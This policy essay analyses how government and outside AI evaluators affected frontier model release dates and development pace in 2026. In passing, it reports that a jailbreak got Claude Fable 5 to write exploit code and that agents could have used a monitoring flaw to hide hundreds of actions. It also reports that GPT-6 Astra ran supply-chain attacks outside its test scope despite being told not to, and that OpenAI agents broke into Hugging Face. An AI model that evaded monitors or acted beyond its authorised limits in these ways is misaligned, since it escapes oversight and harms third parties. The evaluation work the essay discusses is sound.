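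Reviewers often check procedure because outcomes take too long to appear. A bad property loan may take years to fail, and people want to know whether an AI model is dangerous before someone uses it in an attack. Most AI evaluations fall between checking procedure and checking outcomes. They measure what a model can do under test conditions, which is closer to the outcome than a review of the developer's documents, but they do not measure harm.

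Procedural review doesn't have to push people towards the wrong method. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking the same number of steps for each method, for instance by checking only some of the steps in an auction. Auditors could also look harder at the reasons buyers give for avoiding auctions, or audit direct contracts more often. Similarly, an AI evaluator could spend more of its time on models that developers say are exempt from review.

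Even a well-designed review can stop worthwhile activity. Suppose a Brazilian clinic orders vaccines that are worth $120,000 to its patients, and the supplier charges $100,000, including $10,000 of over-billing. If a nervous official cancels the order, this prevents the over-billing but leaves the town $20,000 worse off than if it had bought the vaccines. By contrast, cancelling a $100,000 property loan that will probably recover only $70,000 would probably save $30,000. Both cancellations would appear as slower spending, although only the second is useful.

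Most of the savings institutions' additional lending seems to have been harmful, given the failures that followed. The lending also paid for buildings, whose value Kandrac and Schlusche did not estimate, so the net loss was probably smaller than the cost to the insurance fund. For AI, the balance could differ between models. A company facing a long checklist might abandon a harmless translation model because the paperwork costs more than the model would earn. If the company expected a serious test of hacking ability instead, it would have little reason to hold back the translation model and a strong reason to hold back one that could break into hospital computers.

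## What has government review done to AI release dates?

In June 2026 the US government kept the newest models of two leading American developers away from most users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and most customers had to wait 13 days for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These cases are the most direct evidence so far of how official review affects AI release dates. But measuring the delay a review causes requires knowing when the developer would otherwise have released the model, and nobody outside the company knows that for certain.

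The table includes two delays that developers chose for themselves. CAISI was the American evaluator's name at the time.

| Dates (2026) | Model | Trigger | Reviewer's part | Delay | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Claude Fable 5 | Amazon researchers got around a safeguard | Commerce Department ordered the restriction, and CAISI tested the new safeguard | 19 days | Whether the fault justified any withdrawal |
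| 26 June to 9 July | GPT-5.6 | Government concern about hacking | Officials approved early customers and cleared the full release | 0–13 days | OpenAI still had about two weeks of its own tests to do |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | White House wanted US testing first | AISI reportedly had no access before release | None from AISI | Whether AISI would have found faults to repair |
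| From 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Google released it in phases | US agencies tested it | Under 49 days | How much of the wait Google would have chosen anyway |
| October | GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in OpenAI's own tests | None reported | Release shelved | Whether a later model will replace it |
| November to January | Anthropic's next model | Anthropic raised its own safety standard | None reported | At least six weeks, to training | Whether Anthropic could have started safely in November |

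### A window of up to 30 days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The final order gives the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before release, down from 90, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

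Developers can decline to take part. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the order expressly rejects mandatory licensing or clearance of AI models, but BGR's analysis reports industry fears that the voluntary system will become mandatory.

The order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies had until 1 August to settle the definition and develop a classified test of hacking ability. They had to do this with their existing budgets, so the order added review work without adding capacity to do it.

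Because the review window is limited, the scheme will probably lead to less thorough testing rather than longer waits. The Congressional Research Service says one possible gap in the scheme is that a review may be too short to identify the risks.

The 30 days for government review come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that operate power grids. If those partners then try the model for three weeks, the public could wait more than seven weeks after the government first receives it. But the review need not delay release if it overlaps with the developer's own testing. A developer with five weeks of its own testing left can give the government the model at the start of those five weeks, and the government will finish first. If it waited until its own tests were complete, the review would delay release by up to 30 days.

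Neither of the June cases went through this system, because agencies had not built it yet. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it. Outsiders therefore could not see what the government expected of a model or check whether the government applied the same rules to every developer.

### Fable 5's 19 days

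Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They worded their requests in a way that got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness.

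After learning of Amazon's report, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model on 12 June, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the ban as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

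Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched off both models for everyone. The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but they lost access because of how the government wrote it. A few days' notice might have let Anthropic keep serving at least some of its American business customers.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the main public account of what followed. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Tom's Hardware also reports that CAISI reviewed them before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers began regaining access to Fable 5 the next day.

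CAISI, the public evaluator, therefore helped end the restriction, but the known trigger for imposing it was a private company's report. Transformer's description of CAISI's role as peripheral fits the start of the episode better than the end. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this, and if CAISI thought the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear why its tests did not end the restriction sooner.

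On 26 June, four days before lifting the controls on Fable 5, the government let a set of American organisations resume using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Knowing who would use a model seems to have reassured officials more quickly than a better safeguard on a model that anyone could use.

Anthropic thought the fault was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same software weaknesses, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop anyone from using this technique, and the company could have improved the classifier while the model stayed on sale. The order would then be responsible for all 19 days the model was unavailable, and would have done little for safety.

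But Anthropic was judging its own product. Officials may also have worried about what else people could get from Fable 5 by similar means, and comparing the answers in Amazon's report would not settle that. Anthropic said at the time that officials had not given it detailed written support for their position, so outsiders have mostly Anthropic's side of the argument.

An independent evaluator could have tested Anthropic's claim quickly by giving the same requests to older models. AISI planned to finish its lightest tests in a few days. If CAISI had done something similar before 12 June, the government might have asked for a fix without restricting the model. This is the strongest argument from the episode for spending more on evaluators, but it assumes officials would have waited for the result.

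More testers would have saved less time once the order was in force, because Anthropic also had to build the new classifier and the two sides had to negotiate. In his letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the talks had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. After the controls ended, he wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Neither account gives the number of days spent on testing during the 18 days between the order and its removal.

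When Fable 5 returned, its new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Some users also complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions. This inconvenience may have slowed adoption after 1 July, an effect that a count of days off the market does not include.

Anthropic responded by offering more help with future government reviews, including earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. This could let reviewers do more without new money from Congress, but the company could withdraw the offer, and the staff involved would have less time for other work.

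### GPT-5.6 and the tests it still needed

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only for about 20 partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) calls it the first frontier model an American company had launched with a government-managed access list. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI described a slightly looser process, in which it proposed names and officials gave feedback.

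The full release followed on 9 July. The White House had cleared it after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

Most customers therefore waited 13 days, but the government may not have caused any of that wait. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the launch. Counting from 26 June, those tests would have ended on about 10 July, a day after the actual release. If OpenAI had already decided to finish the tests before launching, the government's request did not delay access for most customers.

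It is also possible that OpenAI extended its testing because it had to wait anyway. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had already spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its safeguards, and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI complained that this kind of process kept the best tools from people who needed them, which suggests it would have preferred to release the model more widely at once. In that case, the delay could be close to the full 13 days. There might also have been an earlier delay, since OpenAI had shown officials the model before 26 June.

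OpenAI held back three models. Sol was the most powerful, Terra performed about as well as the previous generation at half the cost, and Luna was smaller and cheaper still. Customers waiting for Terra were mainly waiting for a lower price. An evaluator with enough staff to test all three quickly might have cleared the smaller two for release first, although OpenAI reported that all three had improved markedly at hacking tasks.

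OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but a government order was keeping its rival's models offline at the time, so OpenAI knew what might follow a refusal. The Next Web also suggests that OpenAI was cooperating to avoid something more coercive.

Critics objected more to the lack of rules than to the length of the wait. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, complained that it had no consistent rules. Developers can plan around a 30-day review if they know about it in advance, for example by starting it while they finish their own tests, but not if they learn of it in the week of the launch. Stern found that published guidelines shortened reviews of new medical devices, which suggests that clear requirements would help here too.

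Both companies accepted that government should have some role. Anthropic wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the American evaluator more money and support, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Developers that already expect to wait for government review have good reason to want it to be quick.

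### Argon arrives in stages

By the autumn, large developers were routinely restricting their strongest models at launch. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and first gave it to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reports that a wider release would come only after testing with US agencies and a small group of partners. Google gave no date for the wider release, according to *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026).

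Newsbricks' *Google Debuts Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Google replaced Argon in the Gemini app with a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November, so ordinary users must have waited at most 49 days for Argon. That limit doesn't show how much of the wait was due to government review. Google was also developing ways to stop Argon if it left its test environment, and might well have released it in stages without any official review.

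These dates show how even a short review could take up much of a model's useful life. If Argon had spent 30 days in government review after its announcement, it would have had at most 19 days in the app before Neon replaced it. A drug usually sells for years after approval, so a month in review takes up a much smaller share of its useful life. Argon would have lost less time in the app if Neon had to wait as well.

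Argon's review did not stop Google from launching other models. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks. Google began selling Neon the day it announced the model and planned a separate version for trusted cyber defenders. Anthropic had similarly split one model into Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Splitting a model this way should reduce the commercial cost of review, because the developer can sell the better-protected version widely while officials decide who may use the other.

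A weakness of splitting the model is that the public version is only as safe as its safeguards. The government withdrew Fable 5 because it doubted those safeguards.

### British testers lose their place

In September the dispute was over which government could test American models first. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it beforehand, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

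Anthropic and OpenAI then released three more models on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. However, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it earlier that month. This seems to conflict with the policy, but American testers may have finished with Astra first.

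AISI's lack of access did not delay the release of any of the four models. However, the institute lost the chance to find faults in time for the developers to fix them before launch.

If British review were compulsory, the American policy could delay releases. Suppose the US government takes 30 days to review a model and AISI takes two weeks. Both could finish within 30 days if they started together, but the developer would wait 44 days if AISI had to wait for the US review to end. Hiring more British testers would shorten only the last two weeks.

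In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI, Britain's evaluator, was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reports that he was confident of continued access but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI has far more funding than its American counterpart, but when it gets access to models depends on decisions in Washington.

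### China's register

China has had binding pre-release rules for much longer. Since 15 August 2023, a company has had to register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public if the service could influence public opinion. The rules don't cover models that a company only develops or uses internally.

The company first assesses its own service or hires someone to do so. Under technical requirements from 2024, the test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, many of them about political content, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000. The company then submits its results, along with information about its training data and safeguards, to the provincial internet regulator. Provincial officials check the application and may test the service themselves before the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, makes the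 final decision. An app built on an already registered model goes through a lighter local process.

The regulator counted 64 services registered between August and December 2023 and another 238 in 2024, for a total of 302. Registrations rose from about 14 a month to about 20. By the end of March 2025 the total was 346.

These figures show that many services are approved, but not how long they wait. The regulator publishes approvals without application dates, and it doesn't publish a matching list of rejected or abandoned applications. Lawyers who help companies register tend to estimate several months, but that may include time spent preparing the application, which a faster regulator could not reduce.

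A single case can be misleading about how much government review delays a release. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, more than five months later. Time in the formal registration process can explain little of that wait, because the final rules had been in force for only 16 days when the chatbot opened. Most of the wait came from uncertainty about future rules and perhaps from Baidu's own work on the product.

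The registration requirement hasn't stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought American frontier companies were rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of them. China might have been closer without the requirement, but shortages of advanced chips could also explain the gap. The exemption for internal work also lets companies train their next model while an application is pending.

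### Delays that companies chose

Some of the longest holds on AI releases in 2026 did not come from governments. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. No outside reviewer is known to have demanded the hold.

OpenAI shelved its flagship GPT-6.1 Astra, which customers would have got in October, but by mid-November it was selling a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol belongs to a cheaper line, with a reported price of $2 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), and may not have done the same work as Astra.

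Anthropic's delay went further because it affected training. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model before it began. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would lose almost half of a three-month lead over a rival that did not pause.

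Anthropic also held back full internal use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, less than the 60–90 days Amodei recommends for the industry. He said Anthropic had used the delay to move people into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

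The true delay is uncertain here too. Anthropic was setting up new computing systems to protect its models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If these systems would not have been ready in November, some of the postponement was unavoidable for a company that meant to use them. But Anthropic also said it would wait beyond January if it was still dissatisfied, so the delay may exceed six weeks.

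The evidence doesn't establish whether outside review influenced the decision to delay. Anthropic had agreed to an independent assessment by METR in October, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says embedded evaluators had begun work. But Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own higher standard and said no safety or security incident caused it.

Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon and Hydrogen in November and Neon on the 18th. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* puts Neon third on an index of overall ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. But Google must have begun building these models before Amodei announced the postponement, so their release is not evidence that Google sped up in response. Any such response would appear later, in the dates when Google and OpenAI begin training their next models.

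The government's holds gave rivals less of an advantage. Fable 5 was offline when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, but OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 only to approved partners. Fable 5 returned eight days before GPT-5.6 reached the public. Because the government restricted both companies within a month, neither gained much time on the other.

### Did work continue behind the holds?

Executive Order 14409 does not regulate training or internal use. Its review takes place before a model is released to partners, and the order states that it does not set up licensing for AI development. Published accounts of the GPT-5.6 preview do not suggest that officials restricted OpenAI's own use of the model either.

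The export order against Anthropic affected the company's own staff, because foreign employees could not use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. For 18 days, some of its researchers may have had to work with older models, such as Opus 4.8. Anthropic has not said how many people this affected or whether it slowed their work, and there are no reports that the company stopped training any models.

Safeguards took up research time as well. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on protection against cyberattacks. Some of those people would probably have been improving models otherwise. The move came before the government intervened, so the government's order can't have caused it. But a review that required equally strong safeguards from every developer could slow research in the same way without delaying any launches.

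Neither company took long to release its next models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks after Mythos 5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna less than 11 weeks after GPT-5.6's public release. A hold that seriously disrupted training should have led to longer gaps, though these might have been shorter without the June restrictions. The table shows only one postponement of training, which Anthropic made voluntarily.

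## Do outside evaluators also speed AI development up?

Evaluators can save developers work as well as delay them. They report security flaws for free and give away their testing software. Their reports may also make customers more willing to buy a model, or politicians less inclined to restrict it.

| What the evaluator supplies | Measure of pace it could affect | Evidence | Without public money? |
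|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of faults | Number and timing of releases, in either direction | Good evidence of repairs, little on time saved | Much of it would still happen |
| Free test software | Mainly time spent in review | Good for evaluators, thin for developers | Probably later, with more duplicated work |
| Hard test sets | Speed of training and internal research | A plausible mechanism | Mostly, since others publish tests too |
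| Outside assurance | Speed of adoption by users | Mainly analogy and assertion | Partly, through private certifiers |
| Cover against stricter rules | All four | Circumstantial | Partly, through non-profits |

### Free repairs

Public evaluators deliberately help developers. AISI says it looks for weaknesses in companies' systems both to inform governments and to help leading developers strengthen their security. The US standards agency, NIST, credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

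One well-documented case is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with another technique to create an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI seems to have found the flaws after the product's release, so its work did not delay the launch.

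AISI spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Between May and August 2025 it sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 during those months.

Government testers attacked early versions of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude. One attack led the company to redesign the safeguard's basic structure rather than patch a single weakness, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director at the time, Beaumont (2025), reported dozens of vulnerabilities across the two companies.

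The testing very probably helped, because the accounts describe specific repairs, though everyone involved had a reason to praise the arrangement. The accounts include no estimate of how much time it saved. The testing also made work for the developers. OpenAI had to supply prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and special configurations for AISI's tests.

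The labour saved was probably small. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, about a year's full-time work for three people. If AISI contributed the same amount for free, it saved OpenAI roughly three annual salaries. But expertise matters more than hours here, and Anthropic values government testers for their knowledge of national security, which is hard to hire for.

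A developer would save more time if early testing prevented a crisis like Fable 5's 19-day withdrawal, but nobody can tell which of the faults found in 2025 would have caused one.

Safeguards have improved while evaluators have been testing them. For some kinds of request, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get around the safeguards of two models released six months apart. Evaluators may have contributed, but developers were also working on safeguards, and AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking after AISI found a general way around them, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

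Much of this help would exist without public money. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, although some decline. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked assessors to review its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the method.

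Non-profits can find serious faults too. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks. The researchers found several flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

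That pilot could have sped up or slowed down internal research. A company that can monitor its agents properly can safely give them more of its research to do, but repairs might also restrict what agents are allowed to do. No one has published a figure for either effect.

### Software and tests that developers can use

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models and scoring the results. Judging by the users AISI names, other evaluators have gained most from it. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then dropped its own system because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and government bodies other than AISI also use Inspect.

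These savings raise reviewer capacity, which without a gate mostly means more testing before each launch.

Developers also benefit from Inspect, though probably less. AISI's list of extensions to Inspect includes Petri, Anthropic's framework for testing a model's behaviour in automatically generated scenarios. Anthropic has plenty of engineers and could have built Petri on its own software, so Inspect probably saved it some programming rather than making the research possible.

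Hard test sets could have a stronger effect, because they give developers something to train towards. If software can score a task automatically, a developer can use similar tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. AISI offers more than 200 ready-made tests that run on Inspect, including tests of coding, reasoning and work with software tools.

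But the collection covers open benchmarks, many of which developers could already get from the academics and companies that wrote them. A public evaluator speeds up training only if it creates a test that developers would not otherwise have had and that measures something they want to improve. A hacking test might meet both conditions, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skills, which developers want to improve. Developers have much less reason to train for a test of knowledge about biological weapons, because a better score would not help them sell their models.

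Rising scores are also poor evidence of faster progress. Brundage and colleagues list several problems with benchmarks, including contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. Suppose a developer trains on an evaluator's 500 public tasks and its model's score on them rises from 40% to 70%. If its score on similar private tasks also rises, from 40% to 65%, the model has gained real ability, but if that score stays at 40%, the model has only learned the public tasks. An evaluator can make this comparison only if it keeps some tasks private, which also gives developers less to train on.

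Joint research might affect training more directly. AISI has worked with Anthropic on how small amounts of corrupted training data can affect a model, and Beaumont describes a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint papers. In Gan's model of the AI race, developers hurried more when safety research became more productive. If real developers behave like that, publicly funded safety research could speed up training even when the researchers never test a commercial model. But this is only a prediction from Gan's model, and AISI's research budget is tiny compared with the developers' own spending.

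### Do customers wait for a good report?

Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would let many customers rely on one assessment, much as standard assurance reports helped cloud computing spread. They also expect audits to help developers win government contracts and businesses get insurance. Some insurers exclude harm caused by AI, and the AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that would let insurers take audits into account.

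The cloud computing analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how audits affect AI sales. Cloud computing was also cheap and convenient and might have spread almost as quickly without the reports. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators or for the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain if more developers bought audits.

Official claims are also weakly supported. OpenAI credits working with AISI and CAISI for "increasing adoption of AI", but gives no figures. The UK government similarly presents AISI's work as a way to build trust and help companies decide how to deploy AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections that the worldwide market for AI assurance could reach $276 billion by 2030, but these projections measure spending on assurance, not how many more people would use AI because of it.

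AI adoption in Britain has risen since the government set up AISI, from 10% of businesses in January 2024 to 25% in January 2026 (DSIT, 2026). But the models also became far more useful over those two years. Adoption reached 49% in information and communication and only 6% in transport, although businesses in both could buy the same tested models. Something other than AISI must explain most of that difference.

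AISI reportedly could not test three models before their release on 22 September 2026. If British customers rely on AISI, these models should have spread more slowly in Britain than earlier ones did, compared with countries where AISI is less well known. The effect might be hard to see even if it exists, because AISI soon regained access and few buyers know who has tested a model.

A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer. A government could give half of its purchasing officials an outside report on a model, then compare what the two groups bought. Surveys that ask whether people would like a certificate are less useful, because people readily say yes to free reassurance.

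An evaluator's report is also more useful to customers if it covers the problems they are likely to face. A bank wants to know whether a model will misread a loan application, while AISI's tests concentrate on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover ordinary errors too.

The timing of an outside report also affects how soon customers adopt a model. Suppose a bank needs eight weeks to test a model, and an outside report would replace five weeks of that work. If the report comes out on launch day, the bank can start using the model after three weeks. If the report comes out six weeks later and the bank waits for it, the bank starts after nine weeks. It still saves five weeks of work, but it adopts the model a week later than if it had done all the testing itself.

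Review could also protect sales by preventing an accident. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example of how one failure can set back a whole industry, including its safer companies. If evaluators prevented such an accident in AI, adoption would be faster than it would have been after the accident, even if no customer read their reports.

Governments may care more about outside tests than customers do, since officials let Fable 5 return only after CAISI had tested its new safeguard.

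Private certifiers could supply much of this assurance. Companies already pay Underwriters Laboratories to test consumer products. Public money would matter most where customers distrust a certifier that the developer pays.

### Testing as cover

Some critics within the AI safety movement argue that evaluations let developers carry on as before while appearing to be under control. A test protects people only if someone has to act on a bad result, and evaluators usually can't force anyone to. Testing also attracts money and skilled people that could go into campaigns for stricter laws.

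The critics also object that testing puts the burden of proof on outsiders. A developer can continue until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous, but the critics think it should have to show beforehand that its work is safe. Evaluators also have reasons to avoid conflict with developers, because they need permission to test unreleased models and often hire from the same companies. The public may then mistake their silence for approval. Butler makes much the same complaint about publicly paid defence lawyers.

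Contract terms that OpenAI has published require assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing, and treat anything they discover by using an unreleased model as confidential. An assessor who was alarmed by a model therefore could not warn the public before launch unless OpenAI agreed. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular.

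The 2026 pilot was also mostly private. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published a broad summary and let the company remove sensitive information. CNA reports that the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, but that they expected future evaluations to be more open. METR's chief executive has conceded that its early work for developers was not meaningful oversight.

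Defenders of evaluation reply that good laws depend on it. Legislators can more easily require a test that already exists than one nobody knows how to run, and an experienced evaluator can enforce the requirement. Some rules now exist, including an EU code of practice that calls for outside evaluation of the most serious risks. Defenders also point out that few people understand frontier models, so evaluators and developers will inevitably hire from the same small group.

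The cover that outside evaluators give developers speeds up development only if it prevents a restriction that would otherwise have happened. GPT-6 Astra shows how hard this is to establish. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs in AISI's pre-release simulations, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests ran without the classifiers that normally block such activity, so they don't show how the public version would behave.

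OpenAI released Astra anyway, and the results became public only later that month. Critics could fairly say the test changed nothing. But AISI did publish the results, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to provide cover for the release. Anthropic had also already launched Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test, which showed that developers didn't need AISI's approval.

The White House Accord fits the critics' argument better, because it included outside audits but no limit on speed. If the government would otherwise have imposed a limit, the audits made development faster. But the executive order of June 2026 had already rejected compulsory licensing, so the audits may not have replaced any limit.

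Comparing governments doesn't settle the question either. Britain's evaluator, AISI, is well funded but has no legal powers, while the EU has legal powers but a smaller role in testing. We would expect this difference if testing displaced legislation, but the European Commission proposed its AI law in 2021, two years before AISI existed, so the lack of an EU equivalent can hardly explain the law.

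Public money probably makes a favorable review more effective at shielding a developer from criticism, because a government's name carries more weight than that of a firm the developer has hired. It can also make a favorable review harder to get, if it pays for an evaluator that finds serious faults and is free to publish them.

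## Which features of AI review would decide its effect on pace?

The effect of more money for an AI evaluator on the pace of development depends on how much work the evaluator receives and on what the rules let a developer do before that work is finished.

### About one model a week

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos, which was far better at hacking, followed two months later, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Launches were more frequent by the autumn. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched at least 11 models between 1 September and 18 November 2026, or about one a week. This count treats two versions of a model with different safeguards as one, such as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (both released on 9 November, according to the software blog Tech Trenches). Some of the 11 were smaller, cheaper models that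 might need less testing.

A reviewer that examined all of them would receive about 50 models a year. If each review took a week and a half, the middle of AISI's planned range for standard tests, the total would be 75 team-weeks, which two teams could do in a year. If each took six weeks, the total would be 300 team-weeks, which would keep six teams busy all year. The reviewer would need more than six teams to avoid a queue when launches bunch together, as when three of the 11 models came out on the same day.

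Deep reviews can also be out of date when they appear. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the month ending 16 March. METR published the report on 19 May, according to its *Featured Research* list, and Anthropic announced Mythos between those dates. The list includes at least seven pieces of work with developers between March and September 2026, two of which evaluated particular new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

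In July, some evaluators said they were getting days rather than weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They also complained about the cost of computing power for bigger tests. Harder tests can be expensive in other ways. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a tougher hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly meant buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

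A test built on 40 of these flaws would cost $2–4 million, or 20–40% of the American evaluator's annual appropriation from Congress. It would also become less useful once the flaws were public, because a later model could have been trained on descriptions of them.

Funding does less to improve evaluators' access to models. Evaluators often share one connection to a model, with a cap on how many requests they can send, so they use up their requests before the testing period ends. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes both the caps and the short testing periods to developers granting access voluntarily.

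Outside reviewers' access can be tightly limited even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They could address only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). More funding would not have given them more time there.

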